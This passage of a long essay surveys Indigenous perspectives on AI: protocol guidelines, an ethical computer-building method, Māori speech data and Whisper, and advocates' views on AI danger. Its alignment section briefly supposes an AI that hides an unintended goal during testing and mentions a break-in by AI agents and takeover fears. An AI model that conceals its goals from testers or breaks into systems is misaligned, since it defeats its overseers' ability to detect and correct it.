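4. Governance based on Indigenous protocols. Communities should adapt old protocols, or write new ones, for the use and rights of AI. Researchers in New Zealand had already done something similar in neuroscience, where they used *tikanga*, or Māori customary practice, to develop rules for handling human brain tissue.
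5. Recognition that all computing is cultural. Designers should know which assumptions they are building in. In his poem sequence *Quartet*, Lewis imagines an AI whose first assumption is abundance and whose first duty is to preserve it for later generations.
6. Ethical design of the whole "stack", which here means everything from the mine to the scrapheap as well as layers of software. The standard is to do no harm. Kite's method for building a computer applies this guideline in the most detail.
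7. Data sovereignty. Communities should control how others collect and use their data, and decide when to share it. The workshop participants kept their audio recordings private and agreed to review the paper before publication, so that knowledge meant only for the group stayed there.

Several of these guidelines, particularly the third and seventh, would change what an ordinary software company does. The guidelines are less clear about conflicts. The Hua Kiʻi team noticed that in some places more than one people claims the same land, so even choosing which language to display could mean taking sides.

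### Building a computer in a Good Way

Kite wrote *How to Build Anything Ethically* in discussion with her cousin Corey Stover, her aunt Melita Stover Janis and the Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan. It matches each step in building a Lakota sweat lodge, a small structure where people pray and purify themselves with steam from heated stones, with a step in building a computer to run an AI program. In Lakota terms, doing something ethically means doing it in a "Good Way", which includes planning for seven generations ahead.

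Long before building a lodge, a person serves as a fire keeper for someone else and learns slowly from elders. The computer's builder would likewise study first with a committee of people who know about computing, ethics and mining. People build a lodge because a family or community needs somewhere to pray or heal, so the builder would also have to explain why this computer should exist at all.

The builder then works out whom the project affects. Kite writes that a company's stakeholders are its directors, shareholders, employees and customers. Her own list starts with the communities where the raw materials come from, the materials themselves and their environment. It then includes the people along the transport routes, those with the knowledge to build the device, those who assemble it and everyone who will use it or be affected by it.

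Taking materials creates a debt. The person who cuts the sixteen willow poles for a lodge offers tobacco, or a piece of hair if there is no tobacco. Stover adds that builders must sometimes look elsewhere for willows rather than wipe out a whole stand. For the computer, Kite suggests starting with fair wages for the humans and meeting the debt to the non-humans by restoring the mined land to health. She also wants funding for research into devices that need no newly mined material.

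Lodge builders pray each time they cross and tie two poles, and the finished frame forms an eight-pointed star. Kite thinks the layout of a circuit could likewise have meaning as well as function. A builder would take special care with the processor and memory, as a fire keeper does with the fire, and starting the program would correspond to the songs that wake the spirits in the stones. Once the device was running, its makers would name it and announce it to everyone on the stakeholder list, explaining what they had built and why. For a lodge, this step includes a feast.

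The last step concerns the end of the device's life. After the season, people take the covers off the lodge. The stones eventually crumble, and everything else can burn or go back to the earth. A computer built in a Good Way would be easy to repair and later take apart for reuse, and its creators would stay responsible for it after it stopped working.

Kite accepts that some of this is impossible today, and that other parts would require technology companies to change radically. An ordinary laptop contains dozens of elements from mines in many countries, and no small team could trace them all, let alone restore the land. The method is still useful as a set of questions, which a large manufacturer could answer much better than it does now. Readers who don't think stones have spirits can follow most of the method, because the duties to miners and their neighbours don't depend on that belief.

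Kite asks what the builder owes the people whose land holds the ore but, surprisingly, doesn't ask what happens if they refuse to let anyone dig. Payment is different from consent, as the people who fished at Celilo Falls discovered. Her question about need does at least allow the answer that nobody should build the thing.

Kite's essay deals mostly with hardware, because she holds that no one can make AI ethically until its physical parts are ethical. She sketches eight streams of protocol for a complete AI system, covering hardware, data, software, use and oversight, and suggests asking the same questions in each. These questions would be hard to answer for a large language model, because its stakeholders would include millions of people whose writing went into the training data, most of whom will never know it was used.

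### Hua Kiʻi, a picture dictionary

One group at the second workshop discovered that all six of its members worked on reviving Indigenous languages, and decided to spend the week building something. Joel Davison (Gadigal and Dunghutti), Michael Running Wolf (Northern Cheyenne) and Caleb Moses (Māori) did the programming, and Caroline Running Wolf (Crow) managed the project. Arista and the musician Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai Pang, also Kanaka Maoli, supplied the Hawaiian knowledge. Arista and Pang were used to joining such projects near the end, as consultants who certify something as traditional. This time they helped choose the project and shaped it throughout.

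The app lets a user photograph an object and see the Hawaiian word for it. *Hua* can mean a word or a fruit, and *kiʻi* an image or the act of picking, so the name also suggests picking a ripe fruit before it falls and goes to waste. A ready-made image recognition model labels the object in English, for example as "fire hydrant", and the app then looks up that label in a table of Hawaiian translations. Moses filled most of the table automatically from an online dictionary, and Arista and Pang corrected the errors and added missing words.

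The model recognised only 90 kinds of object, chosen without Hawaiʻi in mind. "Ski" had no Hawaiian equivalent. The experts could not agree on a word for "backpack", and neither could the people they asked on social media. The team had considered a model with a thousand labels, but it had labels for breeds of dog and none for "dog" itself. Training their own model to recognise things that matter in Hawaiian culture would have needed a large collection of pictures, and they had only a week. They admitted that they had made an English app "with a veneer of Hawaiian".

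Current models can name far more than 90 objects, so that limit has mostly gone. The deeper problem may remain, because a larger model can still divide up the world the way English speakers do. The prototype's main achievement was how the team worked. The project also suggests how far a good process can go when the most important component comes from outside the team.

Michael Running Wolf also wrote a short story about what the app might become. In the story, Hawaiʻi has regained its independence, and visitors must wear a headset running an AI guide called Kuanoʻo. A retired American marketing executive, who was once stationed there as a soldier, lands in Honolulu and learns he will pay a fee for every five seconds of English he speaks in public. Kuanoʻo checks his driving record, his credit history and a "friendliness score", and doubles the fee.

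The story is funny, and it reverses history by making the American the one disadvantaged by his language. It is also rather uncomfortable, because the system does what an Indigenous government wants and protects a language that colonisers tried to suppress, but does so by watching and scoring everyone who arrives. The story gives reason to doubt that putting AI under Indigenous control will settle the ethical questions.

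### Impoverished and abundant intelligence

In *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022), an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, Lewis argued that mainstream AI rests on an impoverished idea of intelligence. He said machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data, had "eaten" the field. Researchers say in papers that it is one approach among several, but tend to drop the distinction when they talk to journalists or funders. Lewis said that being an intelligent member of the Hawaiian community differs from being an intelligent member of American society. It includes contributing to the well-being of the people around you and of the land you are on. He said no standard AI model could handle this.

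Machine learning has achieved a great deal since 2022, so this should not be read as a prediction that the method would soon stop making progress. Lewis's point about what developers measure has held up better. A system can score very well on reasoning or programming tests that don't measure whether it is good for the place where people use it.

Lewis made a similar point about bias. A system can work perfectly and still do harm, though engineers tend to treat bias as an error in the data that they can correct mathematically. His example was Britain's network of surveillance cameras. Making the face recognition equally accurate for everybody would not change the decision to watch a whole town.

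The podcast's hosts summarized the episode in their introduction by saying that mainstream Western ways of building technology "might actually land us with Skynet", the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Lewis himself doesn't mention Skynet or predict a machine revolt in the conversation, and the closest he comes is calling the field's narrow approach "just so dangerous". One could reach the hosts' claim by combining his remarks with the standard argument about why an AI might seek power, but Lewis was making a different argument. He said it was not "a Luddite argument" and that most of the people he talks to want to use these tools and eventually build their own.

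The working group's successor is Abundant Intelligences, a six-year research programme that Lewis directs with Hēmi Whaanga, a Māori linguist at Massey University in New Zealand. For the position paper, Whaanga had written an essay on whether AI would be a revolution for Indigenous peoples or a new coloniser. The programme lists 48 researchers, 13 universities and research institutes and eight community organisations, and does much of its work through local groups called pods. *Making space for Indigenous AI*, an article in The Eastern Door, a newspaper in the Mohawk community of Kahnawà:ke, puts the programme's main grant at almost $23 million. Tikanga in Technology (2025), a New Zealand research report, puts it at $26 million, with another $3 million from a second Canadian grant.

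The grant is large for this field, and so far it has mostly produced plans and networks of people. *Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2025) sets out the programme's principles and methods, drawing on the successful grant application. The New Zealand branch, Abundant Intelligences Aotearoa, describes mentoring and research networks but does not list any finished AI systems. This is partly by design, since the programme planned to spend its first two years mainly on what it calls integrations and the next two on imaginaries, and to turn to intelligences only in the last two. Related work is also going on elsewhere. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (Nichols, July 2026) reports on a gathering at the Montreal institute Mila about creating AI without extracting data from communities.

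### Protocols and technical alignment

Technical alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to notice and correct them when they don't. The protocols in the position paper instead govern who builds a system, for whom, from what, and with what duties to everyone it affects. The paper neither provides nor claims to provide a tested way of controlling a system more capable than its makers.

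A company could follow Kite's method perfectly, paying the miners well, restoring the land, getting permission for its data and announcing the finished system to everyone concerned. Its AI might still have learned a goal that nobody intended, and hide it during testing. The seven guidelines don't include a way for an engineer to find out. Brown's eel behaves properly because its designer decides when it may teach. The developers of a large model can't specify its conduct in the same way, because most of it comes from training.

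Alignment researchers have no guaranteed method either, and their work leaves open whose intentions the system should follow, a question the protocols address. Pechawis wrote in 2018 that he was not worried about rogue machines "going Skynet". He feared "anonymous hyper-intelligences working for governments and corporations", which would carry out economic and military plans based on the same values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples. This could happen only if alignment succeeded in the narrow sense that the machines did what their owners wanted. They would be less accountable to the public than any human official.

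The two dangers need different remedies, and people can reasonably worry about both. Pechawis was probably too quick to dismiss the first, as the break-in by OpenAI's agents suggests. But the danger he raised remains, and better technical control could make it worse if the wrong people held that control.

As a remedy, he proposed that Indigenous people develop AI themselves, with programming languages based on Cree or other Indigenous thought. But he recognized that Indigenous people, who make up about 5% of the population in Canada and 2% in the United States, would build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI even in the best case. For the rest, he imagined teaching curious, self-aware machines Indigenous languages, and perhaps inviting some of them to ceremonies. This would mean trying to influence an AI's values after someone else had built it, and whether it worked would depend on what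 the AI already cared about.

The idea of a covenant has the same problem. *Making Kin with the Machines* quotes the Dakota thinker Vine Deloria Jr., who wrote that respect includes seeking covenants with other forms of life "on a mutually agreeable basis." Like the Crow treaties, a covenant restrains a stronger party only if that party chooses to keep it or someone can enforce it. Good relations with AI may be worth having, but relying on them instead of being able to switch it off would be risky.

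"Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence" doesn't directly discuss whether off switches and constant monitoring are compatible with kinship or make the AI a slave. Families do restrain their members, especially young ones, and a protocol includes limits as well as courtesies. Kite also assumes that devices come to an end and asks how to end them properly. So an AI relative could probably have an off switch. It is harder to say what kinship would mean for a being that its makers can copy a thousand times or retrain until it wants something else, since no human family has had to deal with one.

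### Objections to AI as kin

Some of the first objections came from Pechawis's friends, at a dinner he and his wife gave in early 2018 for mostly Native guests from several nations. When he raised the idea of accepting AI as kin, most of them opposed it, some so vehemently that it surprised him. One guest later explained in an email that companies had already advanced AI as an "exploitative, capitalist technology", and that this did not bode well. Goulet, who was willing to accept an AI himself, thought many Cree people would flatly refuse.

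Pechawis called these fears valid and well grounded. He answered that in Cree understanding, as he sees it, the machines are kin anyway, and that the task is to imagine relationships with them "based not on fear but on love". This does not quite meet the objection, because the guest was worried about the companies, and a person might love a machine and still be unable to do anything about the firm that owns it.

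Others object to how developers make AI. In the Winnipeg Free Press article *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity*, Sinclair (2026) calls it "basically theft" because it uses people's ideas and creations without their consent. The working group would presumably answer with its guideline on data sovereignty, which would require developers to ask for consent first. That could work for new systems, but it offers little guidance on whether to welcome as a relative a model already built from stolen work.

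Another worry is who benefits when people feel close to software. A company that sells a chatbot gains if its customers think of it as a friend or a sister, and it can change the chatbot overnight. Workshop participants raised a related concern that elders might end up talking only to non-human surrogates. But in the traditions the paper describes, kinship does not mean instant affection or trust. Lewis told The Good Robot that peoples differ even about stones. He quoted Kite as saying that for the Lakota all stones can speak "but only some will speak to you", while other traditions don't count stones as relations at all. Protocol decides who may approach whom, and how, whereas chatbot customers have no such rules to rely on.

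The most serious disagreement is over the first claim, that human flourishing should not take priority. *Making Kin with the Machines* concludes that "we flourish only when all of our kin flourish." This is plausible for people, kalo and land, because Hawaiians who neglect the soil go hungry. It is less obviously true of AI. If machines needed ever more electricity and land, and people needed the same land for food, one of them would have to give way, and someone would have to decide which. Many people who worry about AI takeover would say that humans must come first in such a case, particularly if the machines could multiply without limit. One possible reply is that putting humans first has gone badly for most other living things, and for many humans too, because some people always decided who counted as human.

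The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence position paper acknowledges that much remains to be worked out, including whether ideas from particular places can become general guidelines for relationships with AI. A protocol usually develops over generations, among people who live with the same river or neighbours and can correct it when it fails, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

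## Māori speech data and the claim that AI companies colonise

Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, who took part in the Honolulu workshops, work for a Māori broadcaster that makes a different colonial comparison. The coloniser is a company that takes people's data and uses it to build an AI system. The colonised are Indigenous peoples whose ancestors were also colonised, whereas Miller and Smith put all of humanity in that position. This is closer to extractive colonialism than to settlement, since the company wants what people have made and doesn't need to remove them. The comparison is also easier to check than a forecast about superintelligence, because it concerns things companies have already done.

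### Thirty years of radio recordings

Te Hiku Media opened as a radio station in December 1990 in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs to five *iwi* (tribes): Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. New Zealand's governments had spent generations replacing te reo Māori, the Māori language, with English, and many schools punished children for speaking Māori. About 71,000 people speak it fluently today. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) describes a programme in which Cissy Midtgard interviewed elders, mainly so that listeners could hear how they spoke. Staff also recorded important community meetings. The station's archive now holds about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Preserving indigenous languages with AI*.

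About 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region, and Te Hiku wanted them to have access to the recordings. Transcribing by hand was so slow that in 2018 Te Hiku set out to build software to do it. A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with exact transcripts, so Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud. More than 2,500 people took part, producing nearly 400 hours of speech, as Duncan, Leoni and colleagues report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*.

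The usual measure of a speech recognition system is its word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10% as its training data grew to about 5,000 hours. Some of that data is in English because many speakers switch between Māori and English.

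Their paper also describes a model that Te Hiku refused to release. Its engineers had mostly fixed a fault that dropped words when the speaker changed, and the error rate had fallen. But the language specialists noticed that the model no longer transcribed their own region's speech well. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakamua* (forward) sounds like "hakamua". The new model wrote this as *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The engineers fixed the problem partly by adding about 90 hours of recordings with regional accents. A company that judged the model by its average score would probably have released it.

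The 10% figure comes from a test that Te Hiku designed, with 37 speakers. Four of them were born before 1930 and learned the language with little influence from English at home. Te Hiku made its own test because it thought FLEURS, a standard test, was poor. The Māori sentences in FLEURS are translated from Wikipedia, and Duncan and colleagues could hear only four speakers in it, two of whom pronounced the language badly. The translator had also rendered the "heavy" in "heavy traffic" with a word for something physically or emotionally heavy.

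As Te Hiku's model got better at transcribing the oldest speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues suggest this is further evidence against FLEURS, which is plausible given its faults. The model could also have become too specialised, and they acknowledge that their own test favours the speech of the far north. Outsiders can't easily check which explanation is right, because Te Hiku keeps the test private to protect the community's control over it.

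### Guardianship and the CARE principles

Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of its recordings rather than their owner. It wrote a Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence, under which it manages the data and any tools made from them according to Māori custom. Any use must respect the people the data came from, and the benefits must go back to them. In the licence, Te Hiku explains why it does not publish everything for anyone to use. Most Indigenous people lack the money and equipment to profit from open data, it argues, so by giving theirs away "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally."

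Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori," Jones told the Thomson Reuters Foundation in 2023 (*Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*). At the time, Te Hiku was discussing whether to share its technology with other Indigenous communities. Jones said in The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* that each community must keep control of its own data.

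The licence puts into practice Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them, their languages, lands and knowledge. Its supporters cite Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which covers traditional knowledge and oral traditions, and it was among the guidelines in the 2020 position paper. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, set out four principles for handling such data, known as CARE:

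- Collective benefit. Indigenous peoples should gain from the data.
- Authority to control. They should decide how others collect and use it.
- Responsibility. Anyone who works with the data should be able to show how it supports the people's self-determination.
- Ethics. Their rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, from collection to later reuse.

The alliance meant CARE to complement FAIR, an earlier set of principles that encourages scientists to make data easy to find and reuse. The two can conflict, because letting anyone reuse data means giving up control over it.

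These principles give rights to peoples as well as individuals, which raises the question of who decides for a people. An elder can agree to an interview but can't license the whole language. Te Hiku answers to five tribes in one region, and another tribe could reasonably choose to sell recordings or publish them freely. Secrecy also has a drawback, which *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* acknowledges. When communities withhold knowledge to protect it from outsiders, they sometimes keep it from their own members too, and then nobody passes it on.

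### Whisper's 1,381 hours

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation, 1,381 of those hours were in Māori. That is 0.2% of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign.

The number of Māori hours may be too high. OpenAI used software to identify the language of each recording, and *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) reports that most of the translation training audio labelled as Welsh was actually English. Some of the Māori hours could be English too. The paper's best model performed poorly on Māori, with a word error rate of 38.5% on the FLEURS benchmark, compared with 4.2% for English.

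Mahelona, who is Native Hawaiian, and three colleagues at Te Hiku replied in a blog post, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They mainly asked where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and release the result to the world (quoted in Willison, 2023). Mozilla quotes them as calling OpenAI's practice "an unethical approach to data extraction". They added that people with no stake in a language often do more harm than good when they try to provide services in it.

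OpenAI did not respond when the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked for comment. Its website said in general terms that it worked with industry leaders and policymakers to develop AI in a trustworthy way. The paper on Whisper thanks "the millions of people who were involved in creating the data" but does not list the sources, so Māori speakers cannot tell from it whether the data includes their voices.

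OpenAI could argue in its defence that the recordings were already public and that it gave the models away. Someone learning te reo Māori can use Whisper for free, and a small language might benefit from tools that would be unprofitable to build for that language alone. This is a fair point, though a weaker one when the tool gets more than a third of the words wrong. It also doesn't answer the question about permission, because an elder who agreed to be heard on local radio in the 1990s could hardly have imagined a machine learning from the recording.

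### Newer systems

A 2025 survey of the field, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, calls Whisper the most prominent example of a model that learns from huge amounts of imperfectly transcribed audio from the web. Te Hiku's system is still in use. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* gives its accuracy as 92%, and Something for the People's *Peter-Lucas Jones* put it at over 90% in December 2025. The version Duncan and colleagues describe has 120 million parameters (adjustable values), compared with Whisper's 1,550 million.

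Other companies now report far better results than Whisper's original ones. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* advertises an error rate of 3.1% for Māori on FLEURS. This can't be compared directly with Te Hiku's 10% because the tests are very different, and a system that does well on sentences from Wikipedia could still do badly on the speech of an 80-year-old from Kaitāia. But Te Hiku's case shouldn't rest on outsiders doing poor work, because even if a company's system transcribed every dialect perfectly, Te Hiku could still ask who had given the company permission.

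Small projects have become more capable as well. Keegan and Eng built a synthetic Māori voice from less than eight hours of good recordings, according to Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Developers usually expect to need hundreds of hours. The voice had an error rate of 6.78%, which is good by industry standards, and it can run offline on a local computer. Communities that can build their own tools from so little data have less reason to hand their archives to a large company.

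### "Against us or by us"

Te Hiku's example inspired Michael Running Wolf, the Northern Cheyenne programmer who helped make Hua Kiʻi. In *What does the future look like for AI?*, an essay for the Honolulu project, he writes that Indigenous peoples have little choice about machine learning, because it "will be leveraged against us or by us."

The argument depends on how cheap the technology has become. A generation ago, using it required a supercomputer and millions of dollars, so only governments and large firms could do so. Now a small agency can license facial recognition software to identify activists who are protecting sacred land. But a tribe can also build a suitable computer for under $1,000. The tribe could use it to search decades of anthropologists' and linguists' notes on its ancestors, recover lost knowledge, and build a language-teaching program that repeats lessons as often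 as learners need. Running Wolf, whose grandmother spoke only Cheyenne, thinks the benefits outweigh the risks.

The essay suggests mining an archive of Hawaiian newspapers to build a chatbot, without discussing whose permission this would need. Running Wolf said much more about consent in a later interview, Hendrix (2023), *An Indigenous Perspective on Generative AI*. By then he was working on speech recognition for Indigenous languages of North America, very few of which have enough recordings. He proposed combining data from related languages, such as the Wakashan languages of the Pacific Northwest. Because a large pool of data would attract outsiders, he wanted a cooperative to hold it, license it to researchers (including him), and pass on the income. Each community would own its data and could veto any use of it.

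American tribes would find it hard to enforce this on their own. Running Wolf told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that federally recognised tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations but have no authority beyond them, and most scraping happens on servers far away. Te Hiku's licence is similarly limited, since it binds people who ask for the data but not a company that copies a broadcast from the web.

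"Against us or by us" is too simple, since both can happen at once. Te Hiku built its own speech recogniser, and OpenAI still trained Whisper on Māori speech. "By us" also involves outsiders, since Te Hiku has relied on software from Mozilla and the chipmaker NVIDIA, and on money from the New Zealand government. But Running Wolf is right that staying away from the technology would not have kept Māori speech out of Whisper. Dan Te Whenua Walker, a Māori technology leader, similarly argued in Tukaki (2026), *Who Owns the Future?*, that Indigenous communities should help to shape AI, not just consume it.

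### A charge that has spread

By 2026 many people were calling AI companies colonisers. In June a Māori radio station carried warnings from Māori experts about a new form of digital colonisation (Husband (2026), *Digital Colonisation 2.0*). In November the Māori technologist Amber Craig ran a workshop comparing AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, under which Christian rulers claimed lands where other peoples already lived. Craig worries that Māori communities will lose the value of their data if they keep giving it to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill (2026), *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

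That June, Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* also brought the charge to a general American audience. Nick Couldry, co-author of a book on the subject, told Axios that colonisers, too, thought they could take whatever was "just out there". Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin of Pikwàkanagàn First Nation, said American companies are racing Chinese ones and could fall behind if they talk to Indigenous communities. Kyle Whyte warned about this kind of urgency. Brian Ritchie, a member of Chapleau Cree First Nation who founded an AI company, had not personally seen Indigenous people involved in training AI.

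Axios groups several complaints together. One is that chatbots describe all Indian food as rich and spicy. That stereotype is irritating, but it is a different wrong from taking an elder's recorded voice, and a company could correct it without asking anyone's permission.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) make a more careful version of the claim in *Decolonial AI*. Two of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They say historical colonialism involved taking territory, exploiting nature and labour, and directly controlling how societies were run, and they use "coloniality" for the patterns of power that survive it. A company can repeat some of those patterns without taking territory, so this claim is easier to defend than the claim that OpenAI has colonised New Zealand.

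They also warn against some habits that make the charge too broad. Talk of "the West and the rest", or of the powerful and the oppressed, can reduce people's lives to two opposing sides. They also list grand historical narratives of injustice and speaking for the oppressed as pitfalls.

The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru sees a risk of digital colonisation from within Māori society as well as from outside it. He told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data "will simply be re-colonised". But on his blog, he writes that Māori are "perhaps the biggest culprit" of digital colonisation. He mentions Māori who devised new terms for Android phones and Samsung printers and did not share them, and an online dictionary that charges its users. He complains that nobody objects until the practice threatens a Māori business. A dictionary subscription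 may do less harm than he suggests, but Māori ownership still does not guarantee that everyone benefits.

### What the companies took, and how

The comparison with colonisation is strongest on consent. OpenAI took recordings of spoken Māori without asking the speakers, and treated whatever it found on the web as available, much as colonists treated unfenced land as empty. The claim about profit is weaker for Whisper, because OpenAI released the models free of charge. But OpenAI also sells transcription, and Whisper helped build its reputation. There is no obvious way for much of that benefit to reach the people on the recordings.

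A sceptic could reply that OpenAI treated everybody this way, including English speakers, so a podcaster in Ohio has the same complaint without having been colonised. Te Hiku would have to answer by pointing to history. Te reo Māori has so few fluent speakers partly because the state suppressed it, so each recording matters more and a bad model can do more damage. Errors in Māori transcripts may be a large part of what a learner finds online, whereas errors in English are far outnumbered by correct sentences. This seems a good reason to treat the cases differently, although the podcaster's complaint still needs an answer.

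Another important difference between land and data is that people keep their data when someone else copies it. When a settler fenced a valley, the family who had lived there could no longer use it, but Te Hiku still had all its recordings after OpenAI trained Whisper. Te Hiku did lose control over how others used the language, and perhaps some future customers, but nobody went hungry as a result.

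The largest difference between colonisation and AI companies' data collection is the use of force. In the 1860s British and colonial troops invaded the Waikato, and the government confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land across the North Island. No AI company has done anything comparable to get data. But Māori also lost much of their land through purchases and court proceedings. In 1839 the New Zealand Company, a private venture, sold land around what is now Wellington to buyers in London before its agents had bought any of it from Māori. From 1865 a new court turned shared tribal land into individual titles, which settlers found much easier to buy. So the fact that AI companies don't use force doesn't rule out the comparison, although land buyers could rely on a colonial government that had troops.

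Māori could hold the Crown to the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, in which it promised to protect their *taonga*, or treasures. In 1986 a tribunal found that these included the Māori language, a ruling that helped lead to tribal radio stations such as Te Hiku. The treaty binds the Crown but not OpenAI, though the Crown could pass laws on how companies use Māori data.

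## What Indigenous advocates and tribal bodies say about the dangers of AI

Te Hiku Media objects to what companies take from one people. Some Indigenous advocates also ask whether AI endangers everyone, and their answers differ widely. Nina Sangma, a Garo rights advocate, thinks the fear of human extinction is well founded. Kiki King, writing for a California land trust, denies that AI is intelligent but expects it to help ruin the planet. The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments in the United States, mostly treats AI as a matter of sovereignty and opportunity.

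### Nina Sangma on extinction and state violence

Sangma works for the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact, a network of Indigenous organisations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous Peoples’ Realities*, an article for the advocacy group Cultural Survival, she mentions a statement on the existential threats from AI, released the year before and signed by hundreds of AI experts, policy advisers, climate activists and scholars. She writes that it reflects "well founded fears" of a future that may no longer need humans.

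Sangma does not name the statement, and her article is undated. Her description best fits the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. If that is the one she meant, she was writing in 2024. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The statement did not mention regulation, though Sangma writes as if it did. She may also have been thinking of an open letter from March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and asked whether people should build minds that might replace them.

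Most of the article is about governments and companies. In north-eastern India, a law gives the army sweeping powers in "disturbed areas", which overlap with Indigenous lands. In the Philippines, officials accuse Indigenous activists of links to communists, a practice known as red-tagging. Gunmen killed nine Indigenous leaders there in December 2020 after protests against government dams. In 2012, Indian forces killed 17 Adivasis (members of India's tribal peoples) in the mineral-rich state of Chhattisgarh and called them Maoists. A judicial inquiry later found no evidence that they were.

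Sangma argues that when a government already treats Indigenous protesters as terrorists, its software will probably classify them that way too, because officials choose the databases and decide who counts as suspicious. She does not claim that AI selected the victims described above. She reports that authorities in the Indian state of Manipur have begun using facial recognition and drones. The Kuki journalist Makepeace Sitlhou, who reported on the violence there, told Sangma that coordinated online abuse had led to a police case over Sitlhou's tweets. India's Supreme Court halted the proceedings, but Sitlhou had good lawyers in Delhi, which few Indigenous journalists have.

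The link between these cases and extinction is unclear. The article ends by warning that, without vigilance, people will soon be "outsmarted out of existence" by AI, but Sangma never explains how. She may mean this literally, or she may mean a kind of erasure, since she writes elsewhere that "missing data means missing people", and the lines just before the warning are about losing our humanity in a rush for efficiency.

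Sangma's point about who is in charge is the best link between the two dangers. She thinks the record of states and corporations gives Indigenous peoples little reason to expect them to regulate AI ethically. If she is right, the same institutions may also fail to keep AI under human control, so someone who distrusts them over surveillance has a reason to worry about extinction too. Her cases also suggest what can happen to people whose government has little need of them. The Adivasis in Chhattisgarh were living near minerals that companies wanted, and the state did not depend much on their labour or taxes. Jan Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will put everybody in that position by replacing human workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

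One of Sangma's examples fits badly with her warning about being outsmarted by AI. Facebook removed a picture she had posted of Taylor Swift beside someone wearing a swastika, and she asks how a machine that can't tell why a person shared an image could think critically. That was a fair question about automated moderation at the time, but a machine that can't think seems unlikely to outsmart anyone. Both concerns could still be right if AI is weak in some ways and very strong in others, which is quite possible.

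Sangma's support for the extinction statement counts against the view that only comfortable Westerners fear the end of humanity, because she worries about extinction even though she has more immediate things to worry about than most of the signatories did. Her support is not evidence that the danger is real, since she takes the signatories' word for it.

### Kiki King on land, water, labour and spirit

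The Sogorea Te' Land Trust, led by urban Indigenous women, works to return land in the San Francisco Bay Area to Indigenous care. In May 2026 it published King's paper, *AI is Anti-Indigenous, Emerging as the New Colonial Force*. King describes a "colonial playbook" with three stages, infiltrate, occupy and exploit, and thinks AI is well into the third. King says AI colonialism has already spread beyond Indigenous people and is swallowing the whole working class. Like Noah Smith, King puts most of humanity in the place of the colonised, but King's colonisers are people, chiefly technology companies and their investors, who use AI as a weapon.

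The case about land covers the mines that supply AI's hardware, the data centres, some of which burn gas and pollute the air of nearby communities, often Black ones, and the discarded equipment that leaks lead and mercury. On labour, King concludes that "AI is actually people". King writes that labelling one hour of video for training takes 800 hours of human work. Workers in Kenya who did this kind of job testified that they kept seeing the violent images they had had to classify.

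King's argument about spirit is less familiar in writing on AI. King says missionaries abused people to make them ashamed of themselves, and that people cut off from their own spirit could not fight back. In King's view, phones and chatbots now do something similar by replacing company with screens and weakening people's ties to each other and to the Earth. King therefore recommends building community, as well as deleting chatbot accounts and feeding false data to the firms that track people online.

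Water matters both practically and spiritually in the paper. King explains the Lakota phrase *Mní wičhóni*, "water is life", which became famous in 2016 when thousands of people joined the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe to oppose an oil pipeline. Many Indigenous peoples regard water as a relative or an ancestor, so in their view a company that drains a river has wronged a relative and can't make up for it by paying a higher water bill.

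### The water figures

Some of King's water figures are wrong. The paper says that one large data centre can use over 500 million gallons of fresh water a day, and that the country's roughly 5,400 data centres together use more than 1.8 billion gallons a year. At that daily rate, a single centre would use 182.5 billion gallons a year, about a hundred times the paper's national total.

The figure of 500 million gallons a day is probably a slip for 5 million, which King later gives for the largest AI centres. King compares the centre's use to that of a city of 10,000 to 50,000 people, and 500 million gallons a day would be at least 10,000 gallons per person. Five million gallons a day is about 1.8 billion a year, so the first "national" total looks like the yearly use of one very large centre.

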